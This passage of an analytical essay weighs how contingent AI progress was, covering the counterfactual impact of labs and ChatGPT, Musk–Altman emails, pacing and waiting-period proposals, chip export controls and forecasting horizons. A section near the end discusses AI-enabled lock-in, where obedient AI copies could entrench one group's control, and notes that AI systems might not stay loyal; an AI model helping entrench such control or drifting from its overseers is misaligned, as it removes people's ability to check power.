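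A more informative version of Epoch AI's test would use many papers and many attempts at each, with models that can reliably carry out a method once they know it. The share of successful attempts would show how easy each idea is to find from a given starting point. The results would still depend on what counts as success. If a model matched the gain with a completely different method, that would suggest the capability would have arrived on time anyway, but in another form.

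Even a much better test could not settle how much difference the transformer paper made, because the models capable of attempting it are built on transformers and were trained on thousands of descriptions of how transformers work.

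## How much difference one laboratory or product launch makes

A laboratory produces many papers and makes many decisions, so losing a laboratory could matter much more than losing a single paper. Nobody can rerun the history of AI without OpenAI, but economists have measured how much one person matters by studying cases where the leader of a country or scientific field died unexpectedly.

### Leaders and scientists who died

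Comparing a country's growth under different leaders can mislead, because a bad economy can force a leader out of office. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after.

Some change would appear by luck. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², the difference between two T-year averages has variance 2σ²/T even when leaders make no difference. Jones and Olken divided the square of each actual change by this amount and called the average J. It should be about 1 if leaders don't matter, and it was 1.31. The excess gives the size of the effect:

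θ = σ·√((J − 1)/T)

Here θ is how much yearly growth rises when a country gets a leader who is one standard deviation better. With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5 years, θ is 1.5 percentage points a year, a large effect for a whole economy. The true effect is larger if successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, because the formula treats each new leader as unrelated to the last.

The leaders' deaths did not raise or lower growth on average. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year afterwards, but other countries did worse under the next leader. A change of leader had the largest effect on growth in autocracies, at 2.1 percentage points. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies or under autocrats whose countries had political parties, so one person seems to matter a great deal when nobody can stop them.

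We can know that leaders matter without knowing which ones did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. Identifying which leaders mattered is even harder in AI, because there are only a handful of founders and no long series of growth rates for each.

Science is a closer comparison. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. It took 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked and compared them with similar subfields whose stars were still alive. After a death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which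 is small enough to be chance.

The newcomers took these subfields in a different direction. Most of the growth came from papers that didn't cite the star's work, and outsiders produced 38% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. Losing a leading figure changed the kind of research done in these fields much more than the amount.

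Applying this result to AI is risky. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending it to fields where research needs so much specialised capital that a few large teams dominate, and the development of leading AI models has become such a field. An outsider can move into a vacant subfield of biology with an ordinary grant, but may need hundreds of millions of dollars to do the same in AI. The deaths also removed people from existing subfields, so the study doesn't provide evidence about what happens when nobody starts a field.

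### How the three laboratories began

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at University College London. In 2010, they and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks. Few investors took this goal seriously. Hassabis and Legg met their first big backer, the investor Peter Thiel, through a conference on the future of technology that Yudkowsky had helped to start. Google bought the company in 2014.

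OpenAI was largely a reaction to Google's lead. But Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, testified that it essentially came about because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If Musk is right, an insult at a party may have led to the founding of OpenAI and later to ChatGPT.

The dates make this doubtful. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson puts the quarrel in 2013, while another account puts it at a birthday party in July 2015. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of emails from Musk's lawsuit against the company, shows that the plan was already under way by then. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Musk about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought nobody could stop AI and it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.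 A month later he sent a plan for the laboratory, and Musk replied, "Agree on all". A quarrel in July would have come too late to start the plan, and if it happened in 2013, nothing came of it for two years. The quarrel may have made Musk more willing to pay, but Google's lead was reason enough to start the laboratory.

Musk's support looks harder to replace. In November 2015 he told the other founders that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. The actual donations were much smaller. OpenAI put them at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). So Musk supplied at most about a third of the money, though his promise may have attracted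 some of the rest. Altman told Musk in a 2023 text message that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk, according to Roytburg's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). But Musk had been attacking the company, so Altman had a reason to be generous.

Recruitment could also have gone differently. On 11 December 2015, the day of OpenAI's public announcement, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to offer everyone large sums not to join. Musk asked whether Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, had given "a solid yes". Altman answered that Sutskever had just given his word.

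By 2017 the founders saw they would need much more money, and they fought over who would be in charge. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a proposed division of shares that gave Musk 51.2% of a new company, and Altman, Sutskever and their co-founder Greg Brockman 11% each. Sutskever and Brockman objected that Musk could end up with absolute control over AGI. Musk told them to leave or to continue as a non-profit, and stopped his funding. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left the board the next month, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion.

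These emails are better evidence than anyone's later memories, but the parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to use. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the jury found only that Musk had sued too late. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whose account is right either.

Anthropic came out of another disagreement at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research, left at the end of 2020 over the company's direction and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind, led the first funding round of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round of $580 million in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November. If it had collapsed a year earlier, Anthropic would have had to find most of the $580 million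 elsewhere.

The three foundings were also linked, since DeepMind's sale to Google prompted the founding of OpenAI, and OpenAI brought Anthropic's founders together. Suppose DeepMind had a two-in-three chance of succeeding, and each later laboratory had a two-in-three chance of existing if the one before it did. The chance of getting all three would be 8/27, or about 30%. The list of leading companies can therefore depend heavily on chance even if each company was likely given the one before it.

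### Estimates from months to decades

People who worry about the risks of AI have argued online about how much these laboratories sped it up. One participant guessed that something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years later without OpenAI. Another guessed that even if the laboratories gave AGI research a ten-year head start, they brought AGI itself forward by less than four years. A third had thought that others believed the effect was 10 to 40 years, while a fourth put the chance that it was more than a decade at about 3%.

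The guesses are partly about different things. The first is about a system like ChatGPT and the second is about AGI. A long delay at the beginning may shrink by the end, because someone who starts ten years late has much better chips and can repeat the early work quickly. Some of the other guesses are about the influence of everyone who worried about AI risk, not of one company.

The main disagreement is about what was holding AI back. If it was the price of computing, somebody would have built large language models once they were cheap enough to build. If it was a lack of insight, or of conviction that large models were worth building, years could have passed before anyone used cheap chips to build them.

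A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose nobody else would have risked more than B million dollars on an unproven language model, compared with Cottier's estimate of $49 million for GPT-3. If the cost of matching GPT-3 falls by a factor F each year, they have to wait

t = ln(49/B)/ln F

Chips alone give an F of about 1.5 at recent rates. Better methods raise it, by a factor of 1.6 on Gundlach's low estimate or 3 on an estimate by Ho and colleagues:

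| What makes the model cheaper | F | Wait if B is $10 million | Wait if B is $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and fast progress in methods | 4.5 | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |
| Chips and slow progress in methods | 2.4 | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |
| Chips alone | 1.5 | 4.0 years | 9.8 years |

The delay ranges from one year to almost ten, although every row uses the same chips. It is long only if other companies are very cautious and their researchers make no progress while they wait.

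Google and Microsoft were also building large language models before OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. Google trained one with 11 billion parameters in 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. Both came after GPT-2, OpenAI's much smaller model of early 2019, so they weren't wholly independent of it, but Google had also trained large language models before GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's model, and without OpenAI that last increase might have taken one to four years.

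DeepMind's effect on language models looks smaller. Its researchers discovered Chinchilla scaling, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 3.7-fold gain. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, that gain equals at most 11 months of progress. This estimate leaves out DeepMind's effect on other people's ambitions. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, and nobody has measured how much money or talent the win brought into AI.

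### A world without them

One published alternative history imagines that nobody had worried about the dangers of AI, and that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. Its writer presents it as a story, not as evidence, but it is useful because it sets out a specific sequence of events.

In this scenario, AlexNet still wins its contest, and researchers still develop the transformer for translation. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies sell language models as a dull cloud service for tasks like answering customers and negotiating with suppliers. The public hears little about them until 2025. Hobbyists notice that larger models work much better but can't afford to go further, and the big companies quietly copy the idea. By early 2027, those companies are spending billions and using much better chips than developers had in 2024. Progress is so fast that AI mostly catches up with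 a well-known forecast for our own world, and people start to take safety seriously when it is probably too late.

The slow start is believable. In this history, the cost of training a model like GPT-4 eventually falls from $100 million to several million. If that means a 20-fold fall over four years, chips improving 1.49-fold a year would account for a factor of 4.9. Better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of 4.1, or about 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than even Gundlach's estimate.

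The fast finish is much less believable, because it needs a second change unrelated to the missing laboratories. Virmajoki's rule was to make one exact change and leave everything else alone. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, pressure during the pandemic leads it to license its technology to companies like Intel and Nvidia, which removes a bottleneck in chip production. Without the licences, the late starters would have to wait for chips. But a licence doesn't transfer the specialised suppliers and decades of experience that ASML's machines depend on.

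Low demand until 2026 would also slow chip development, so developers in 2027 would probably not have the chips we have. They would also need time to build data centres. They would probably catch up somewhat, but the story gives no good reason to expect them to catch up completely.

OpenAI's results suggest that companies without safety researchers would still train models on human preferences, contrary to another assumption in the story, that the cost would largely deter them. In 2022, OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had received this training to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company that cared only about profit would want that improvement because customers would pay for it. Researchers who cared about safety did much of the early work on the method, so it might have come later without them.

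### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one widely reported estimate it had 100 million monthly users two months later. The effect of the launch is easier to judge than the effect of the laboratory, because we can imagine that OpenAI existed but kept its chatbot private.

Other companies had unreleased chatbots. Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 but let only selected people test it, partly because it feared that wrong answers would hurt its reputation. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022. Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, that August, but it never became popular. So ChatGPT succeeded both because it was good and because OpenAI released it.

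Rivals changed their policies quickly. Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine in February 2023. In March, Anthropic released Claude, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in two countries, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its own.

Money and public opinion moved too. These figures come from Nvidia's accounts, Stanford University's AI Index and surveys by the Pew Research Center:

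| | Before or around the launch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue | $3.8 billion (August–October 2022) | $14.5 billion (August–October 2023) |
| Private investment in generative AI | about $3 billion (2022) | $25 billion (2023) |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) |

The launch of ChatGPT caused only part of this. Newspapers had reported in October 2022 that Microsoft was negotiating a further investment in OpenAI, which Microsoft announced in January 2023. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and GPT-4's release in March 2023 would have impressed investors anyway. Microsoft's search chatbot also ran on GPT-4. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, a similar surge of interest would probably have begun within about six months.

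During the 2023 surge, quarterly additions of AI computing power grew about 6-fold, compared with 2.5-fold in each year afterwards. If they had grown 2.5-fold in 2023 too, they would have been about 2.4 times smaller at the end of that year, a difference of about 11 months of growth at the slower rate. ChatGPT caused only part of that difference. Large data centres take about two years to build, so its effect on capabilities would have appeared mainly in the models of 2025 and later, not in GPT-4.

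Without OpenAI, a popular chatbot could have arrived much later. Google and Anthropic each had a chatbot and a reason not to release it. Google could also have added language models to its search engine and email instead of releasing a separate assistant. The launch of ChatGPT may therefore have mattered more for how people use AI than for when AI became capable, since the underlying models would have been much the same without it.

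### Owners, structures and promises

Chance events and single decisions affected who controlled the technology more than when it arrived or what form it took. In September 2017 OpenAI could have become a company majority-owned by Musk, or Brockman and Sutskever could have left to start another. If Musk had won control, Microsoft might never have become OpenAI's main backer. He had said in 2016 that Microsoft's first offer, cheap computing in return for a promise to promote its products, made him feel "nauseous". But Musk too wanted OpenAI to build large models and overtake Google, so it might well have produced similar systems under his ownership.

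OpenAI's move towards profit depended less on chance than its ownership did. Brockman and Sutskever worried in 2017 that a data centre alone could cost more than $100 million, and Musk had already written that starting as a non-profit might have been a mistake. Field describes an account of Altman's views in which the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky might have offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. But it is hard to imagine donors supplying the billions that any laboratory would later need for training if it wanted to stay at the front.

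Other parts of the structure could easily have been different, because companies with similar models have organized themselves very differently. In early 2025, DeepMind was part of a listed company, a hedge fund owned DeepSeek, a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and Anthropic had a trust with the power to appoint directors. These arrangements reflect what the founders feared and who funded them.

Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed that a company could reach that level of capability without such a policy. If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI instead of co-founding Anthropic, the first policy might have come later or looked quite different, although governments were beginning to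 ask for similar commitments.

A governance structure that founders could have chosen differently may also be weak. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The founders had been free to choose the board's powers in 2015, but by 2023 employees and investors had a great deal to lose if the board used those powers.

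## Whether deliberate restraint changes the course of AI

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but could not keep him out, because employees and investors had too much to lose. Barnett and colleagues expect a similar result whenever anyone tries to hold AI back. They argue that people can delay but not prevent a technology that brings large, quick advantages.

Barnett and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, builds automation, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks the invitation shows that they don't really believe automation is inevitable, since something inevitable wouldn't need recruits. But they accept that people can change the timing, and they want automation sooner, so recruiting is consistent with their view. Their interest is a reason to check their examples carefully, but it doesn't justify dismissing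 the argument.

### The case that restraint must fail

Inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the order of invention is largely fixed, and that inventions appear soon after they become possible. In 1886, for example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Famous examples like this favour their conclusion, though, because ordinary discoveries seem to be made independently by more than one person much less often.

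Prerequisites can also leave the order of development largely open. As Drago points out, nothing forces people to develop tools for cyberattacks before tools for defending against them. If five inventions all depend on electricity but not on one another, people could make them in 120 orders.

Barnett and colleagues also compare Spain with the Aztec empire, and infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. The two societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and a hereditary nobility. Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but that doesn't explain why people didn't use wheelbarrows.

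Even societies that developed the same technologies could do so at very different times. People in Mesopotamia were writing by about 3200 BC, more than 2,000 years before the earliest known writing in Mesoamerica. The comparison is good evidence that isolated societies often reach the same technologies eventually, but it gives little reason to think they do so quickly.

The last premise is that AI has no substitute. Barnett and colleagues think this because AI could in principle do any task, and they think a country without it would quickly fall far behind. By comparison, a country can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do much the same job, but it has no such replacement for nuclear weapons. Barnett and colleagues also cite cases in which controls failed. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and American limits on strong encryption collapsed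 within five years in the 1990s.

Drago objects that the claim becomes narrower. At first, technologies appear almost spontaneously once they are possible, but later only those with a decisive advantage are inevitable. He also calls the argument unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that anything people failed to develop wasn't decisive. The objection is fair unless someone estimates a technology's advantage before knowing whether people built it, as Hill and Stein did for proteins.

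Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so governments and investors paid to create one. He hopes that AI built to assist people could similarly become a substitute for AI built to replace them, because workers will pay for tools that keep them employed. He warns that this market will be strongest while most people still earn wages. If so, the form AI takes is path-dependent, since early automation could leave assistive AI without customers.

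Barnett and colleagues argue that subsidies might not be enough to make AI that assists workers competitive with AI that replaces them. A tool that helps a cleaner still needs a cleaner in every room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once. Wind and solar power succeeded largely because they became cheap, but an assistive tool will always have the extra cost of somebody's time.

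### Different routes to the same place

In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist responds to the comparison of humanity to a stream by pointing out that a lot of the world's water is not in the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The essay also argues that the route matters even if the destination is fixed. In its example, Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left lasting border disputes.

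Other critics have debated online whether technological histories converge at all. One argument is that a single event can make them diverge permanently. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had retaliated, there might be no AI industry today.

The opposing argument is that automation is inevitable, but people can still decide who owns it and who benefits. It rests on an example from printing. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful for a script with thousands of characters than for an alphabet. Computers have since made typesetting easy in both Chinese and the Latin alphabet.

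These arguments are compatible, because Petrov's case is about whether a civilisation survives long enough to converge, and the printing case is about what happens if it survives. Even with printing, convergence took centuries, and Europe had changed greatly by the end.

### When competition removes the choice

In a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that whether determinism is true depends heavily on scale. Anyone who studies one engineering team sees many choices. Over large areas and long periods, economic and military competition narrows those choices, even if nobody wants it to, because societies that adopt a powerful technology defeat or outgrow those that don't, and others copy it to survive.

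If Dafoe is right, a society has more freedom when its rivals are weak or far away. Japan's rulers restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries while no strong power threatened them. American warships ended this policy in the 1850s, and Japan industrialised within a few decades.

Competition also takes time to punish restraint. Suppose AI raises one country's growth to 10% a year, while a rival that refuses to use AI grows at 2%. After t years, the adopter's economy has grown relative to its rival's by a factor of

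(1.10/1.02)^t

This is 1.08 after one year and 2.13 after ten. The rival could probably withstand a year's wait, but not a permanent refusal. The argument from competition is therefore stronger against a ban than against a pause, unless AI gives its owner a sudden military advantage.

Rivals can also agree to slow down together. Critics of the Mechanize essay object that it treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when people could get better at it. They see a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

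In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

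Kaplan also warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable.

### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and cloning

Substitutes make nuclear power easier to give up, as Barnett and colleagues argue, but they don't determine whether a country does so. France and Germany could both burn coal and gas, yet France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. American utilities started almost no new reactors for three decades after the late 1970s, but demand has returned, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power from a reactor due to be restarted at Three Mile Island. Restraint has delayed nuclear power in some countries but hasn't prevented its use worldwide.

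The history of nuclear weapons fits determinism less well than the determinists suggest. Restraint had little effect on whether the weapons existed, but it probably had a large effect on who controlled them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

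The comparison with AI is imperfect because a bomb needs rare material that inspectors can look for, whereas anyone who steals a model can copy it. But training a leading model takes scarce equipment, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that the specialised supply chain for AI chips gives governments significant leverage.

Human cloning is the clearest case of restraint so far. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but there is no credible report of a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues reply that only about one generation has passed, and that a country would wait decades for any benefit from cloning. That delay is a good reason not to expect the same restraint with AI, which can bring benefits within months.

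In making the first point, they concede more than they intend. If people could hold back AI that outperforms them at everything for as long as they have held back cloning, it would not arrive until the 2050s. However long people hold back a technology, they cannot prove that they have prevented it forever, but a generation is long enough to change the laws and institutions that will deal with it.

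Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, also don't believe people can prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They want to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. They agree with Barnett and colleagues that people can only delay it, but the two groups disagree about whether a delay would be worthwhile.

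### Why a six-week delay may cost only a few days

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants it to slow down. He also announced there that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

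The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The difference arises mainly because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving methods during the six weeks, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company loses only the extra research that the new model would have done if it had been ready earlier.

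A simplified calculation shows how this turns weeks into days. Suppose a new model would make research m times as fast, and the company has to do without it for D days. It could have done the same work in D/m days with the new model, so the delay is

delay = D·(1 − 1/m)

| How much the new model speeds up research | Delay from waiting 42 days |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

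The project's own model is much more complicated. In this simple version, the project's figure of two or three days would correspond to a new AI model that speeds up research by about 5% to 8%.

The delay could instead be close to the full six weeks if dangerous capabilities depended on the next large pretraining run and better methods could not substitute for it. It would also be six weeks if Anthropic had stopped all its research. But if another company reached these capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not affect when they first appeared.

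If Lifland is right, Anthropic also gave up less of its lead than Amodei implies. The next model may reach customers six weeks late, which costs the company money, but its research would be only a few days behind. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether this was a real delay, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and needed the time and chips for later training. People outside the company can't easily check this.

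Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, besides postponing the run, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. Depending on how hard these employees are to replace, the move could slow capabilities research for longer than the postponement does.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post says safety problems also forced OpenAI to slow down in the autumn. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so its restraint was more voluntary than OpenAI's.

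### Restraint that lasts longer

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The AI Futures Project's model gives these median delays if companies keep to the rule for every new model:

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
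|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are longer than the waits because slower research postpones the next AI model, which then starts its own waiting period late.

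A waiting period also matters more if progress is fast. If AI's contribution to research doubles every 90 days, using a model that is 14 days behind makes that contribution about 10% smaller. If it doubles every 30 days, the contribution is about 28% smaller. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If AI speeds up research less than they expect, a waiting period would have a smaller effect, but there would also be less need for one.

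Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Amodei's offer of 14 days absurdly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland is more positive about the offer, partly because it gives companies practice, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

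Limiting the compute used for research would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that if companies could spend only 15% of their compute on capabilities research from January 2027, the period of rapid AI-driven progress would come about a year later. In their illustrative example, a company initially spends 64% of its compute on this research. The rest would go to customers and safety research, so companies could still earn money from their chips. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, prefer to combine such a cap, which slows research immediately, with a waiting period, which has longer-term benefits.

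All these estimates come from one group's model, or from people using it, so they don't confirm one another. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes instead that better methods depend on having more compute for experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. The paper notes that this assumption is contestable because it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Postponing one run would probably matter little in this model too, as long as the company kept buying chips and using them for experiments.

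Developers may also recover some of the lost time once a restriction ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if the limits end suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. If chip supply grows 2.5-fold during a year-long limit, a company could start a much larger training run the day after the limit ends. It still couldn't catch up fully at once, because it would have missed a year of learning from larger models. Governments could avoid most of the sudden jump by relaxing the limit gradually.

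### Chip export controls

A government can impose restraint on companies in another country. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A government can also change such decisions quickly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and by July it had agreed to allow them again.

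Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If China's grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the current American level in about 2.4 years (ln 9/ln 2.5). But Amodei thinks American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers can partly make up for having fewer chips by using efficient methods, reading published research and training on the outputs of American models.

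Nobody knows how much of the ninefold gap the controls caused. American companies were spending much more and might have bought most of the chips anyway. The controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which could shorten the delay in the long run.

There is some historical evidence for both sides. Britain could not keep its machine designs at home, but China kept most of the world from making silk for centuries after it began exporting the cloth. Advanced chips may be more like silk, because a stolen design is of little use without the machines and experience needed to make the chips.

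Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage, which is computing power rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, having more chips will be like having more researchers. This argument fails if China gets the chips, so export controls may affect whether American companies can risk restraint. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less advanced models and methods to copy or steal.

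### Decisions that could become permanent

Past decisions about who controls a technology usually had less effect over time, as leaders died, officials changed an institution's aims, and rivals overtook whoever was ahead. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove several of these sources of change.

The founders of an institution could train AI systems to follow its rules and then use exact copies to enforce those rules indefinitely. Human officials interpret rules differently as generations pass, but people could check each copy against the original. Leaders might also live much longer, or leave behind AI systems that shared their values. Once a civilisation had discovered most of the technology it could use, new inventions would no longer upset the balance of power.

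MacAskill's argument can hold even if the timing of AI is fixed. Suppose superintelligence will arrive in 2035 whatever anyone does, and two coalitions are equally likely to build it first. A small event could then decide which coalition succeeds, and the winner could use AI to make its position permanent. This would be the kind of lock-in Arthur described, but without the new technologies and owners that eventually displaced Remington.

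The OpenAI board's failure to remove Altman shows one way AI could make control last longer. The board lost largely because the company could not operate without its staff. If AI systems had been doing the work and had obeyed whoever held formal control, the board might have won. The same change could let a government ignore strikes or do without soldiers who might refuse its orders.

Control would last this way only if the AI systems stayed loyal over very long periods, which current training methods can't guarantee. Permanent control is also less likely if several countries or companies keep comparable systems, since they could go on competing and limiting one another. Export controls and pauses therefore matter even if they delay AI by only a few months, because that delay could change whether one group or several have such systems.

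## What this means for long-range AI forecasts

A delay of a few months could decide whether one group or several have advanced AI, but nobody can forecast AI to within a few months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the typical expert puts a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance on AGI by 2065, assuming it comes this century. More research could reduce the part of that 26-year spread that comes from ignorance, but not any part that comes from chance. It is easier to tell the two apart if we know how forecasts go wrong in a chaotic process, a path-dependent one, and one that follows a steady but noisy trend.

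### The horizon of a chaotic system

In a chaotic system such as Lorenz's heated fluid, a small error δ₀ grows to δ₀e^(λt) after a time t. Suppose a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches some size Δ. It then fails at the time T for which

δ₀e^(λT) = Δ

Dividing by δ₀ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = ln(Δ/δ₀)/λ

If we measure the starting point ten times as precisely, δ₀ becomes δ₀/10 and the horizon becomes

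ln(10Δ/δ₀)/λ = T + ln 10/λ

The gain is always ln 10/λ, however good or bad the first measurement was. Each further step of that length costs another tenfold improvement.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), for example, shows that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. If we know the position to within the width of an atom, the uncertainty is as large as a disk after 12 bounces, because 5^12 is 244 million. If we know it only to within a hundredth of a millimetre, we can predict about five bounces. Measuring the position ten times more precisely adds about 1.4 bounces. To predict 24 bounces, we would have to locate the ball 244 million times more precisely than the width of an atom.

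If the same formula applied to AI, λ would determine how far a given improvement in information extends a forecast. Tenfold better information would add 3.3 years if the difference between two almost identical histories doubled every year, but only 3.3 months if it doubled every month.

The horizon applies only to details, since averages such as the weather of a typical March remain predictable.

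### Branches and averages

In Arthur's market with increasing returns, a forecaster knows that either A or B will take all new sales, but if they start evenly matched, each has a 50% chance. Averaging the two outcomes gives an even split, which can't last. People who average over AI scenarios can mistake the average for a likely outcome in the same way. If the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating AI, we should not expect them to share it equally.

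Forecasts of a path-dependent process become more accurate as the process unfolds. With the barriers at a lead of 20 adoptions, a technology that leads by 10 has a 75% chance of winning, and one that leads by 18 has a 95% chance. The weather never settles into one outcome, so forecasting it three weeks ahead is as hard one year as the next.

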